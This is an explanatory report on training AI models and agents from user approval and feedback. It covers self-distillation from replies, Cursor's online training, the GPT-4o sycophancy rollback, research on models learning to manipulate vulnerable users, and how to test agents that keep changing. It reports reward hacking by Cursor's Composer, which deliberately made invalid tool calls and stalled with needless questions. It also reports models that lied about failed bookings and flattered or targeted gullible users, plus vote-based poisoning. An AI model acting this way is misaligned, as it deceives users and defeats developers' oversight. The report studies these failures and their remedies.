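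*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) separates two kinds of signal in written replies. Evaluative signals, such as "That's wrong", show how good an action was, while directive signals, such as "use fiscal quarters", show how it should have been different. Directive signals are rarer but give the model more detailed guidance, so the system trains on both.

Language models can sort replies like these, but they often misclassify tactful ones. Kongsilp asked Qwen3-32B to write politely unhappy and sarcastic reactions to an assistant's work, then to classify them. The model classified about half of each kind as approval.

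Many real replies also contain little to learn from. Li and colleagues had an AI model check whether users' first replies were relevant, specific and useful for improving the answer. Feedback was fully usable in 97.0% of tasks in *MemoryBench*, where a language model plays the user, but in only 50.4% of tasks in a collection of real conversations. That collection had been selected for containing feedback, so the share in ordinary traffic is probably lower.

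### Learning from the next message

A model can often fix its answer as soon as it reads a user's complaint. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) use this ability to train the model, with a method called Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO). They give the model the original request again, with the user's next message attached as a hint. The model then recalculates how likely it would have been to write each token of its original answer, rather than writing a new one.

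If x is the conversation so far, o is the user's next message and yᵢ is the i-th token of the answer, each token gets the score

Aᵢ = log P(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log P(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens).

Training makes tokens with positive scores likelier and tokens with negative scores less likely. In the researchers' example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet," and the user objects. With invented probabilities, the scores might be:

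| Token | Probability before the objection | Probability after it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "YES" | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0 |
| The comma | 0.60 | 0.06 | −2.30 |
| "water", once the comma is there | 0.70 | 0.63 | −0.11 |

Here, most of the penalty falls on the comma, where the answer should have stopped. A thumbs-down would have penalized the whole answer, including the correct "YES". If the user changes the subject, the scores stay close to zero and the model barely changes.

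Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that training on these scores maximizes what the user wants if users choose their replies in a certain idealized way and the model updates by Bayes' rule. This argument shouldn't carry much weight. Users are more likely to complain after a bad answer than after a good one, so a model that strictly followed Bayes' rule would take a complaint as evidence that the bad answer had been given, and raise that answer's probability. SDPO works because the prompt instructs the model to use the message as guidance.

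The experiments are better evidence. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 real conversations from WildChat, a public collection. They trained one version on conversations selected for signs of feedback, roughly 3% of the collection, and another on a random sample.

| Test | Before training | Selected conversations | Random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| General requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
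| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Math and coding (ArenaHard) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

These gains are small, with almost no change for random conversations. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, improved more on general requests (37.9 to 46.1) but got slightly worse at math and coding. When the researchers trained that model to imitate the answers in the conversations, its score on general requests fell to 18.9, so the improvement must have come from the users' replies.

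The users were real, but they were replying to GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, not to the models in the experiment, and they were not given the retrained models afterward.

The tests of changing preferences used simulated users, one of whom liked short, casual answers for beginners. A judge preferred the trained Qwen3-4B to the original over 85% of the time after 50 interactions and over 95% of the time after 200. When the user's preference reversed after 250 interactions, the model soon adapted. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another and kept the earlier ones.

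This shows that SDPO can replace an outdated habit, but the conditions were very favorable. The simulated user was instructed to comment only on whether each answer fit the preference, and the same model then served as the judge. A real manager, by contrast, might mention fiscal quarters only once, in November.

### A correction that reaches everyone

SDPO trains on the whole message without determining how widely it applies. If a developer trained a shared model on the sales manager's "fiscal quarters, please", the model could start using fiscal quarters for other firms too.

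Li and colleagues try to prevent this by training two small add-ons to a frozen model. The first learns only from Fixes, or requirements, and changes the model's default behavior. The second learns from Specs, or preferences. It reads the request and a draft answer, then outputs either "keep" or "apply" with a suggested change. In the real conversations, Qwen3-8B classified 19% of the points as Fixes, 43% as Specs and 38% as Null.

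| Average score on *MemoryBench* | Qwen3-8B | Ministral3-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 49.2 | 49.8 |
| SDPO | 49.6 | 48.7 |
| First add-on only | 51.9 | 51.4 |
| Both add-ons | 55.9 | 53.2 |

Separating the two kinds of feedback seems to help. When the researchers trained Ministral's first add-on on Fixes and Specs together, its average fell from 53.2 to 51.1. Without the "keep" examples, a version trained on real conversations dropped from 69.7% to 57.6% on instruction-following, probably because it kept revising answers that were already fine.

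Training on real feedback helped less. Ministral gained about 4 points on instruction-following and 2.5 on general requests, but only about 1 on new requests from the same source as its training data. In an office agent, one manager's Spec could still affect another manager's report if their requests look alike, because the second add-on receives the task and the draft but not the identity of the person asking.

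Dong and colleagues avoid the question of scope with Online Experiential Learning, a method that learns about the task instead of the user. The model writes down lessons from many attempts at a game, and training then builds those lessons into its parameters. The method works much like SDPO, which uses one user's reply instead.

Training on the lessons helped much more than training on the records they came from. In Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, a 4-billion-parameter model won 7.5% of games before training, 7.8% after training on raw records and 21.4% after training on lessons. A model also learned better from its own experience than from a larger model's. In Frozen Lake, where the player crosses a grid without falling into holes, a 1.7-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 7.3% to 31.1% with its own lessons and to 22.7% with a larger model's.

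The rules of a game are the same for every player, so a model can safely apply a correct lesson to everyone by default. These results are therefore more relevant to learning how software works than to learning what a manager likes.

### What happens after weeks of learning

Most of these experiments cover only a few rounds of training. Kongsilp followed small models through 127 simulated "lives" lasting 14 days to a year. Each day, a model attempted 30 tasks and a simulated user reacted. Each night, the model trained on the attempts a judge had accepted.

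The choice of judge greatly affected scores on WebShop, the online shopping simulation. Scores run from 0 to 100, and the model started at about 14.

| Who chose the lessons | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| A program that knew the true outcome | 63.2 |
| A program that knew the user's real verdict | 41.6 |
| The model itself | 27.0 |
| The model itself, after reading the user's words | 23.1 |
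| Nobody (no training) | 14.2 |

The models that judged their own work had averaged 45 to 55 on day 7, so a one-week test would have made them look successful. Kongsilp let five models that also read the user's words run for a year. They ended at an average of 5, below their starting average, while a model judged by the true outcome ended at 61.

Kongsilp then trained a separate, frozen model to judge the users' reactions. In one experiment, it scored polite farewells as successes. One user wanted loafers, but the shopping agent bought nothing. The user thanked it for trying and left, and the judge gave this reaction its top score. Three of the five lives collapsed after learning from one to three such failed attempts on the first night. Few attempts were accepted that early, so a single failure could make up most of a night's training.

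A stricter judge first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict. With this judge, four of five models scored 53 to 60 on day 14, close to the 63 of models judged by the true outcome. But clear verdicts provided only about two lessons a day, and by day 60 the four models' scores had fallen to between 9 and 22. Kongsilp doesn't know why. Few of their lessons were failures, and in an earlier experiment, lives with even fewer lessons had kept their gains for two weeks.

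Even a perfect interpretation of a user's reactions can't reveal what the user didn't know. In a customer-service test, the customers couldn't see the company's database, so they sincerely thanked the agent after it had made the wrong change. Of the attempts that the judge accepted, 80% were failures. The share of test tasks that the larger models, with 1.7 billion parameters, completed fell from 23% to 4%. Similarly, the sales manager might thank the agent for a report without knowing that its totals wrongly include returned goods.

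Across 97 of the shopping lives, those that learned from more failures ended with lower scores (a rank correlation of −0.81). This is partly circular, since a model that has collapsed has only failures to learn from. The skill was also very basic, as the models mainly learned to press the "Buy" button. They bought something in 19% of tasks before training and in 99% after training with the true outcome as judge, but their purchases matched the requests no better. Larger models may judge themselves better and lose skills less easily, so the exact decline probably won't carry over to a commercial agent, but the advice to trust a verdict only when the user could check the result should still apply.

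### Forgetting earlier skills

Training can damage a model even when every lesson is correct, because its skills share the same parameters. Suppose g_new is the direction in the parameters that increases the error on a new task fastest, and g_old is the same for an old task. Training on the new task takes a small step of size η in the direction −g_new. The error on the old task then changes by approximately

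−η × (g_old · g_new).

The product in brackets is positive if both tasks require similar parameter changes, in which case training on one improves the other. If it is negative, training on the new task increases the error on the old one. Training only on new examples does nothing to prevent this, and people may not notice until a user asks for the old task.

Kongsilp's customer-service test probably shows this effect. Some of the models learned only from attempts that had truly succeeded, about three quarters of which were airline tasks. The larger of these models improved from 28% to 35% on airline tasks but fell from 32% to 10% on telecom tasks, which they never practiced. The tests were small, but telecom scores fell in all six runs that used only true successes.

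Developers can limit forgetting by mixing old examples into the new training or by penalizing changes to parameters that earlier tasks depend on. They can also confine learning to a small add-on, which tends to reduce both learning and forgetting. Li and colleagues add a term to the training objective that keeps the model's predictions close to those of the original.

The source of the training answers also matters. Dong and colleagues compared training on answers written by the version of the model being updated, called on-policy data, with training on answers from a copy that could see the lessons. With on-policy data, the model improved more at the game and kept nearly all its ability to follow instructions. Training on the copy's answers clearly reduced that ability. A likely reason is that on-policy training adjusts answers the model already tends to give, so it needs smaller changes.

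None of these measures can make up for a model learning the wrong things. Kongsilp tested four add-on designs, some meant to protect earlier learning, on models that judged themselves. Scores for all four designs fell from 46–53 after one week to 26–38 after two.

### Cursor Tab

The best-documented commercial example comes from Cursor, which makes a code editor with autocomplete and agents. All the figures about its products here are the company's own. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. The programmer accepts a suggestion by pressing the Tab key.

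A useful autocomplete model also has to know when to suggest nothing, since a wrong guess is distracting. An earlier product, GitHub Copilot, apparently used a separate filter to hide suggestions that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trains the model itself to hold back, using rewards. In a simplified version, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept the suggestion with probability p, showing it is worth

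0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

This is positive only when p is above 25%, so a model that maximizes its reward shows a suggestion only above that threshold. The ratio of the penalty to the reward sets the threshold, as in the tests that Kalai and colleagues propose, but the model never has to state a probability. Cursor's real reward also accounts for the suggestion's length and the chance to make further suggestions.

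The policy-gradient formula is valid only for actions taken by the current version of the model. After each update, Cursor therefore has to give the new version to users and collect fresh data, which took 1.5 to 2 hours in 2025. RLinf points out that methods that compare a group of responses to the same prompt, such as GRPO, don't work here because a programmer sees only one suggestion at a time.

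Jain reports that the new model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. If the 28% is a relative increase, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and the benefit was fewer interruptions. For example, if the old model's acceptance rate were 25%, users would have rejected 75 of every 100 suggestions. The new model would have made 79 suggestions instead, of which users would have rejected about 54.

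RLinf's reproduction raised a small model's score from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, higher than the score of a model about 20 times larger. But the engineers didn't have enough real users and used an AI model to judge the completions, so the reproduction doesn't independently confirm the original result.

### Composer and its two reward hacks

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does longer jobs that involve reading files, running commands and changing code. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company trains it on users' reactions. They argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it, so training on real use avoids the error that comes from simulating users.

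Each cycle has four stages:

1. The company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version.
2. Software converts users' responses into rewards.
3. The training program adjusts all the model's weights.
4. The company tests the new version for regressions and, if the results are good, releases it.

This takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day. The speed keeps the data almost entirely on-policy. Jackson and colleagues say that even then the signal is noisy and progress requires large batches.

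They compared versions of Composer 1.5 by giving them to different groups of users:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edits remain in the code | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The first two changes are small but are in the same direction. A kept edit is better evidence than a click because the programmer has had time to find mistakes. The company doesn't give starting levels or margins of error, so it is hard to tell how much users gained.

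The same training also produced two cases of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In one case, Cursor had been discarding any example with an invalid tool call, so an ordinary failed attempt could be penalized but an attempt with an invalid call could not. Composer began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which Cursor describes as deliberate. Engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

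In the other hack, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of its reward depended on the code it wrote, and a question contains no code. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a good edit scores 1, a bad one −1 and a question 0. An edit that is good with probability p then scores 2p − 1 on average, so asking scores higher whenever p is below one half, even if the user's answer wouldn't help. The share of Composer's responses that contained edits began to fall sharply. The company noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward, though it doesn't say how.

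In Tab, a reward of zero for doing nothing works well, because a programmer who gets no suggestion can keep typing. But someone who has asked an agent to repair a program still needs the repair if the agent does nothing. The reward for asking a question should therefore depend on what the answer adds to the work, as it does in CLEAT.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk with real users but also more likely to be caught, because people with work to do will object. They add that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. That is true by definition, but in both hacks the reward did not capture what users wanted. Complaints can expose a hack only if it annoys people, and some hacks don't, as OpenAI found in 2025 when an update made GPT-4o flatter its users.

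## Failures when user approval becomes the training signal

A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer when they clicked. A developer who trains on it usually also hopes that the answer was true and good for the person, and that they would still approve of it after thinking it over. Ratings are useful because the answers people like usually have these qualities, but a well-liked answer can lack any of them.

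Suppose the sales manager asks the agent, the evening before a board meeting, whether a forecast of 20% growth is any good. The forecast assumes that the largest customer will renew its contract, and the customer has said it probably won't. The agent could give any of these replies:

| Reply | Approves now | Would approve on reflection | Good for the manager | True |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It's a strong forecast." | Yes | No | No | No |
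| "It depends on a renewal that the customer says is unlikely. I'd take it out." | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| "Your last three forecasts were too high. Let finance do this one." | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| "Two board members disliked your last presentation." | No | No | No | Yes |

The manager is proud of these forecasts and would reject the third reply even after a week's thought, even though following it would turn out well. The fourth reply is accurate, but it can only make the manager nervous the night before the meeting. Training on immediate ratings favors the first reply.

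What is good for someone is the hardest of the four to train on, because somebody else may have to decide what that is. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses the person's own values as the standard. It calls people "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments aren't authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. By that standard, an agent that replaces the manager's judgment with its own can also do harm, even if its advice is sound.

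### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this behavior sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of accuracy or the users' own interests.

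The company trains its models on several reward signals at once, for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It also changed how memory was used and brought in fresher data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own.

OpenAI's "early assessment" is that the changes, in combination, "may have played a part" in the sycophancy. It believes that they weakened the primary reward signal, which had held sycophancy in check, and that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but the company has no evidence of a broad effect. The popular claim that thumbs-up clicks caused the flattery is stronger than OpenAI's own, and OpenAI's account includes no experiment that removed the changes one at a time.

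It is also unclear how new the use of ratings was. Willison (2025) was surprised by how recent it seemed, but OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, describes thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an established part of how the company shapes its models.

Adding a reward for user approval can weaken the primary training signal's influence, even if the scores from that signal stay the same. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.4 in users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings have weight w and the primary signal has weight 1 − w, the candid answer earns 0.8 − 0.4w and the flattering one earns 0.5 + 0.4w. The flattering answer earns the higher reward when w is above 0.375.

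The update did well in tests before release, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for a while. In A/B tests, where a small group of users tries the new version, people seemed to like it. OpenAI judges those tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. Thumbs ratings are the same kind of data as the new reward, so a good result was likely whether or not the answers had improved.

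Some expert testers said that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy. The company weighed these impressions against the positive numbers and decided to launch the model, which it later called "the wrong call".

By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT adds to every conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It promised to:

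- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good;
- give hands-on testing more weight and add tests for sycophancy;
- let volunteers try some updates in an "alpha" phase before release;
- announce even subtle updates, along with their known limitations.

These changes would help the company catch a bad update, but they do not change the reward. OpenAI had promised to do that in the earlier post, which says it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and would give long-term satisfaction heavy weight. Experts told Fortune (2025) that the problem had no easy fix and affected the whole industry.

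Some users' approval also lasted. The Decoder reports a later backlash when OpenAI scaled back the traits that had made people attached to GPT-4o. Those users might have given the same thumbs-up if asked again a month later.

### What people's ratings miss

Ratings of another company's model show a similar pattern. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, had a language model classify more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user left moral judgments or personal decisions to Claude. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for such harm received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

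Some conversations also showed signs that harm had already happened. When users had acted on Claude's advice against their own values, for example by sending a message it had drafted and then regretting it, the share of thumbs-up ratings was well below average, but it was above average when users had come to believe something false. Ratings therefore reflect harm that users notice, but someone who has just adopted a conspiracy theory with Claude's help may be grateful and give a thumbs-up.

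This evidence is only correlational. Each rating applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The classifier makes mistakes, and people who click on ratings aren't typical users. Severe cases are also rare. In a separate sample of 1.5 million ordinary conversations, fewer than one in a thousand had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs.

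### Targeting the users who reward bad answers

Months before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when a model trains only on user approval. Language models played the users. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training, with KTO, a method that needs only thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They then collected new ratings of the updated model and repeated the process until the ratings stopped improving.

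| Setting | What earned a good rating | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-like talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage it |
| Booking a trip with a broken tool | Not hearing about the error | To claim that the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky choice | Trying it and having a good experience | To leave out the risks |
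| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

In these runs, every simulated user rewarded bad answers. That is realistic for the booking task, where no user could see the tool fail, but not for therapy, where many people would value a hard truth. The researchers therefore reran the therapy setting with only 2% of users open to manipulation. The model learned to encourage harmful behavior in those users and to answer the other 98% appropriately. The vulnerable users' background descriptions hinted that they were gullible or overly dependent on the chatbot, but the model also learned to target them when the descriptions lacked this hint and differed in some other way.

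Having a majority who prefer sound answers doesn't protect a vulnerable minority if the model can tell the two groups apart. Suppose 2% of users are vulnerable and rate harmful answers 1 and sound ones 0, while everyone else does the reverse. A model that gives everyone sound answers averages 0.98, and one that gives everyone harmful answers averages 0.02. A model that gives harmful answers to the vulnerable users and sound answers to everyone else averages 1. The majority rate only the answers they receive, so their ratings don't discourage harmful answers to people with different backgrounds.

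This also makes the behavior hard to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change even in models trained on users who were all vulnerable, and showed none when only 2% of users were. Reading the model's reasoning may not help either. When Williams and colleagues had a model write out its reasoning before answering, it almost always justified the harmful answer as good for the user.

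The result is limited because the researchers chose settings where they expected harmful behavior and wrote the instructions that made simulated users reward it. They argue that this doesn't matter much as long as a small share of real people give such ratings, which seems plausible. They also found the same increase in harmful behavior with Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. However, all these models are from 2024, and no developer is known to train on user ratings alone.

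*The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (2026) covers how to measure and detect manipulation aimed at vulnerable users. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health with people in the United States, Britain and India. It measures changes in what people believe and do, which is a better test of manipulation than asking whether they liked the conversation. It doesn't study training on users' ratings, so it can't confirm or refute the 2% result.

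### Noisy and unrepresentative ratings

Approval can also mislead when users aren't vulnerable. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative feedback in real chats followed an unsatisfying answer, so complaints contain information. But training on such feedback raised scores on the conversation benchmark MTBench and not on a harder benchmark. A strong model didn't necessarily do better when it used the feedback to rewrite a weaker model's answer than when it answered from scratch.

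Collecting more data reduces random error but doesn't correct a bias in who responds. Suppose 900 of 1,000 users prefer short answers and 100 prefer long ones. If 1% of the majority and 20% of the minority leave ratings, the developer gets nine ratings from the majority and 20 from the minority. The minority then supplies 69% of the ratings, and would still do so with a million users in the same proportions.

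### Hostile users

People often cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay as a system that users trained to be abusive, but it is uncertain how much Tay learned from them. Microsoft released it on Twitter in March 2016 and soon took it offline after it posted racist and sexist messages. Microsoft's *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) blames a coordinated attack on a "vulnerability" but doesn't explain the mechanism. According to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter (2016), a student newspaper, Tay would repeat a message when a user wrote "repeat after me", which requires no learning. eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* reports that Tay began by parroting users and later produced offensive posts of its own. That could be a sign of learning, but it doesn't show that users' messages had changed the underlying model.

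There is better evidence that malicious votes can do this. In laboratory tests on models with 7 billion parameters, *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) found that such votes could make a model assert false claims to other users while its general abilities stayed the same.

### Changing the person who gives the rating

In Williams and colleagues' advice setting, the model influences simulated users before they rate it. The users are unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. Those who try it have a good experience and rate the rest of the conversation more highly.

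Suppose, as an invented example, that users who try an option give an average rating of 0.9 and users who don't give 0.5. If honest advice leads 20% of users to try it, the average rating is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.58. If one-sided advice leads 80% to try it, the average is 0.82. The one-sided advice gets a higher average rating even though no user rated the advice itself any higher.

Williams and colleagues concede that this setup is unrealistic, but cite earlier work that found similar incentives in recommender systems, which choose what people see next. In the assistance games described earlier, a robot that can change θ (what the human wants) could likewise earn reward by making the human easier to please.

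### Remedies and the failures they address

| Remedy | Failure it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed judgments | Approval that people later regret | OpenAI promised this but showed no test |
| Several reward sources | A model exploiting one signal | Partial success in simulation; not enough for GPT-4o |
| Limits on each update | Large changes from a few bad ratings | Did not stop the hostile votes in laboratory tests |
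| Consent | Training on conversations without permission | Does not test the model's behavior |

**Delayed judgments.** A manager knows much more when rating the forecast advice after the board meeting than the night before. The low ratings from Claude users who regretted their messages suggest that delayed ratings would capture some harm that immediate ones miss. Cursor already uses a delayed signal by checking whether an agent's edits remain in the code.

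Waiting to measure satisfaction doesn't help people who never discover the mistake, or whose preferences the system has changed. It could even increase the reward for manipulation, because a model rewarded for satisfaction months later has more time to influence what satisfies people. Williams and colleagues trained models over conversations of up to ten steps and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods improve.

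GPT-4o had several reward signals, so having more than one isn't enough to prevent these failures. In a weighted sum, a high enough user rating can offset any low score elsewhere. A veto prevents this. Williams and colleagues had another model, GPT-4o mini, remove conversations it judged harmful before each round of training. They tried versions of the veto based on a general instruction, a written list of principles and a five-point scale of harm, and one that used the vetoed conversations as examples of what to avoid.

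The vetoes often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was best overall. In the booking task, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and instead discouraged people from traveling, which the judge was less likely to catch. In the therapy and political settings, the judge caught most of the harmful answers, but the model still learned harmful behavior from the borderline ones the judge let through.

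The researchers also mixed in standard safety data, up to 75% of the training examples. This barely reduced the harmful behavior in the therapy setting but improved the model's scores on safety benchmarks, so a developer who checked only those scores would have thought the added data had worked.

A reward model trained for several goals may be a better training signal than raw user ratings. Sharma and colleagues tested one that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to elicit disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and used the reward model to choose from growing sets of these answers. The chosen answers were about as likely to be disempowering as the rest. The reward model didn't strongly favor such answers, even though users' ratings might suggest it would, but it didn't select against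 them either.

Replacing users entirely with AI judges would also have a drawback, because people's reactions contain information that language models miss, according to *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026).

**Limits on each update.** Developers can subtract a penalty from the reward for moving away from the original model. With the usual penalty, the best policy multiplies the original odds of one answer over another by

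exp(difference in reward ÷ β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a flattering answer starts with a 10% chance and earns 0.5 more than a candid one. With β = 0.1, its chance rises to 94%. With β = 0.5, it rises to only 23%.

The penalty applies to good and bad changes alike, so it slows useful learning too. It may also become less effective over repeated updates. If the developer measures each update from the latest release instead of the original, the 23% becomes 45% after a second update and 69% after a third.

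This remedy has done poorly in tests. Hillel and colleagues used two training methods that compare the model with a reference copy, and malicious votes succeeded under both. Kongsilp gave self-judging models several add-on designs, two of which also made later updates smaller, but the models with those two declined like the others. Limiting updates gives people more time to notice a problem, but the training still moves the model in the wrong direction.

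People may object to a company training on their conversations even if the model improves, and clicking a thumbs-up button is weak evidence that they consent. Anthropic, for example, keeps rated conversations longer than ordinary ones, according to Sharma and colleagues, and a user who clicks may not expect that. The sales manager also can't consent on behalf of the customers whose names and debts appear in the conversation, whatever the law requires of the company.

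A clear opt-in, like the one Meta used for BlenderBot 3, deals with the first objection. But the people who opt in may differ from those who don't, which could make the feedback even less representative. Opting out also doesn't protect users from the effects of other people's feedback. In the 2% experiment, a vulnerable user who shared no conversations could still receive the harmful answers that the model had learned from other people's ratings.

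## Testing and regulating an agent that keeps changing

A test before release covers one version of an agent, with one state of its memory, on one set of requests. Suppose the sales agent prepares 300 test reports without a serious mistake. An agent that made serious mistakes in 1% of reports would have only a 5% chance of doing this (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%. This conclusion may not hold if the agent's parameters, its memory or the requests change.

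### How a test result expires

An update to the parameters can damage skills that the new training never touched, as happened with telecom tasks in Kongsilp's customer-service test.

Memory is harder to test because it differs for every user. *When Statisticians Can Also Be AI Engineers, What Could We Build?* (Zhu, 2026) defines an agent as a language model operating through a harness that includes its memory. By this definition, two managers with different saved notes are using different agents. If each of 20 notes can be present or absent, there are about a million (2²⁰) possible memories, and a developer can test only a few of them.

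Freezing a model doesn't preserve its test results, because the requests it receives can still change. Suppose a firm's agent makes mistakes in 1% of routine reports and 20% of reports that combine currencies. If a tenth of the test reports combine currencies, its error rate is 2.9%. If the firm expands abroad and half of its reports combine currencies, the rate rises to 10.5%. The agent can also cause requests to change. Moghaddam and Alipour point to research on preferences that drift because of the interaction itself.

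### Fixed tests and performance in use

A developer can compare versions of an agent directly by giving them all the same fixed set of tasks with known answers. The test set becomes less useful with heavy reuse. Suppose 20 versions would each succeed on 70% of all possible tasks, and the developer tests them on the same 1,000. If luck affects each version separately, the best score will be about 73%. A developer who picks that version and reports its score will overstate how good it is.

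Measurements during use cover the requests people really make and include the early mistakes that count toward regret. But real requests don't come with known correct answers, so the developer has to rely on users' reactions. An apparent improvement may also be due to easier requests that month. Developers can control for this by randomly assigning users to the old and new versions.

Researchers have seldom measured people and AI systems changing together. Moghaddam and Alipour reviewed 50 works and found that both the people and the AI adapted in only seven, while neither adapted in 23.

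### How many bad updates get through

At one release every five hours, Cursor would release about 1,750 versions of its coding agent a year. If one in a hundred contained a harmful change and tests caught 90% of those, about 17.5 harmful versions a year would go into testing and about 1.75 would reach users. Both rates are assumptions, since Cursor hasn't published either.

The tests would also reject some harmless versions. If they reject 5% of them, they would raise 87 false alarms a year, compared with about 16 correct ones. Engineers who find nothing wrong five times out of six may start to approve rejected versions without checking them.

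### What each check can miss

Regression tests rerun old tasks on a new version to see whether anything has got worse. They can't detect harm on tasks they don't include, and they can miss a slow decline if each drop is too small to distinguish from random variation. If each update lowers an agent's success rate by 0.1 percentage points, a test with 1,000 tasks won't reliably show the difference between one version and the next. After 50 updates, or about ten days at Cursor's fastest pace, its success rate will have fallen by five points. Comparing each version with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the decline.

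A developer can also give a new version to a few users first, which limits how many people a bad one reaches. But a small trial can miss rare harms. If a version does something harmful in one conversation in 10,000, there is a 14% chance that it won't happen in the first 20,000 conversations. Averages over all users can also hide harm to a small group, like the vulnerable 2% of users in Williams and colleagues' experiment.

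Some problems may not appear until after the next release. According to Jackson and colleagues, Cursor's Composer currently gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. They expect agents to do longer jobs in the background, with users checking in every few hours or less often. If feedback took a day, Cursor could release four more versions before learning how the first had done. The company is also exploring versions of Composer for particular organizations. Each would need its own tests and would have fewer users to find its faults.

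Monitoring detects changes only in what the developer measures. Cursor tracked how often its agent edited code, but OpenAI had no comparable measure of flattery when it released the GPT-4o update.

If monitoring reveals a problem, the developer can roll back to the previous version. Rolling back restores the old parameters but doesn't recover deleted files or recall sent emails. Notes that the bad version saved also stay in users' memory stores, where the restored version will read them. The developer can find and remove these notes only if it recorded which version wrote each one.

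### Checking results repeatedly

Frequent monitoring with ordinary confidence intervals makes false alarms more likely. A 95% interval has a 5% chance of missing the true value when the developer checks once. If two versions are equally good, and the developer checks ten times as data accumulate and acts as soon as the interval excludes "no difference", the chance of a false alarm is about 19%. With enough checks, a false alarm becomes almost certain.

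A confidence sequence avoids this. It is a series of intervals C₁, C₂, … such that, for a true value μ,

P(μ is in Cₜ for every t) ≥ 0.95.

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one after each conversation, with a set probability that all of them contain the true value. The developer can therefore check the results after every conversation and stop the test at any point. An ordinary confidence interval is only guaranteed to have its stated probability of containing the true value if the number of conversations is fixed in advance.

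One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a betting game. Suppose a developer wants to know whether more than 10% of conversations end in a complaint. It starts with an imaginary $1, which it multiplies by 2 after each complaint and by 8/9 after each conversation without one. If the complaint rate is exactly 10%, the average multiplier is

0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8/9 = 1,

so the developer can't expect to gain. At lower rates, it should expect to lose. By Ville's inequality, a theorem about such games, the money then has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. Reaching $20 is therefore good evidence that the rate is above 10%. If the real rate is 20%, this takes roughly 70 conversations. To get a confidence sequence, the developer plays a similar game against every possible rate and keeps the rates against which it hasn't reached $20.

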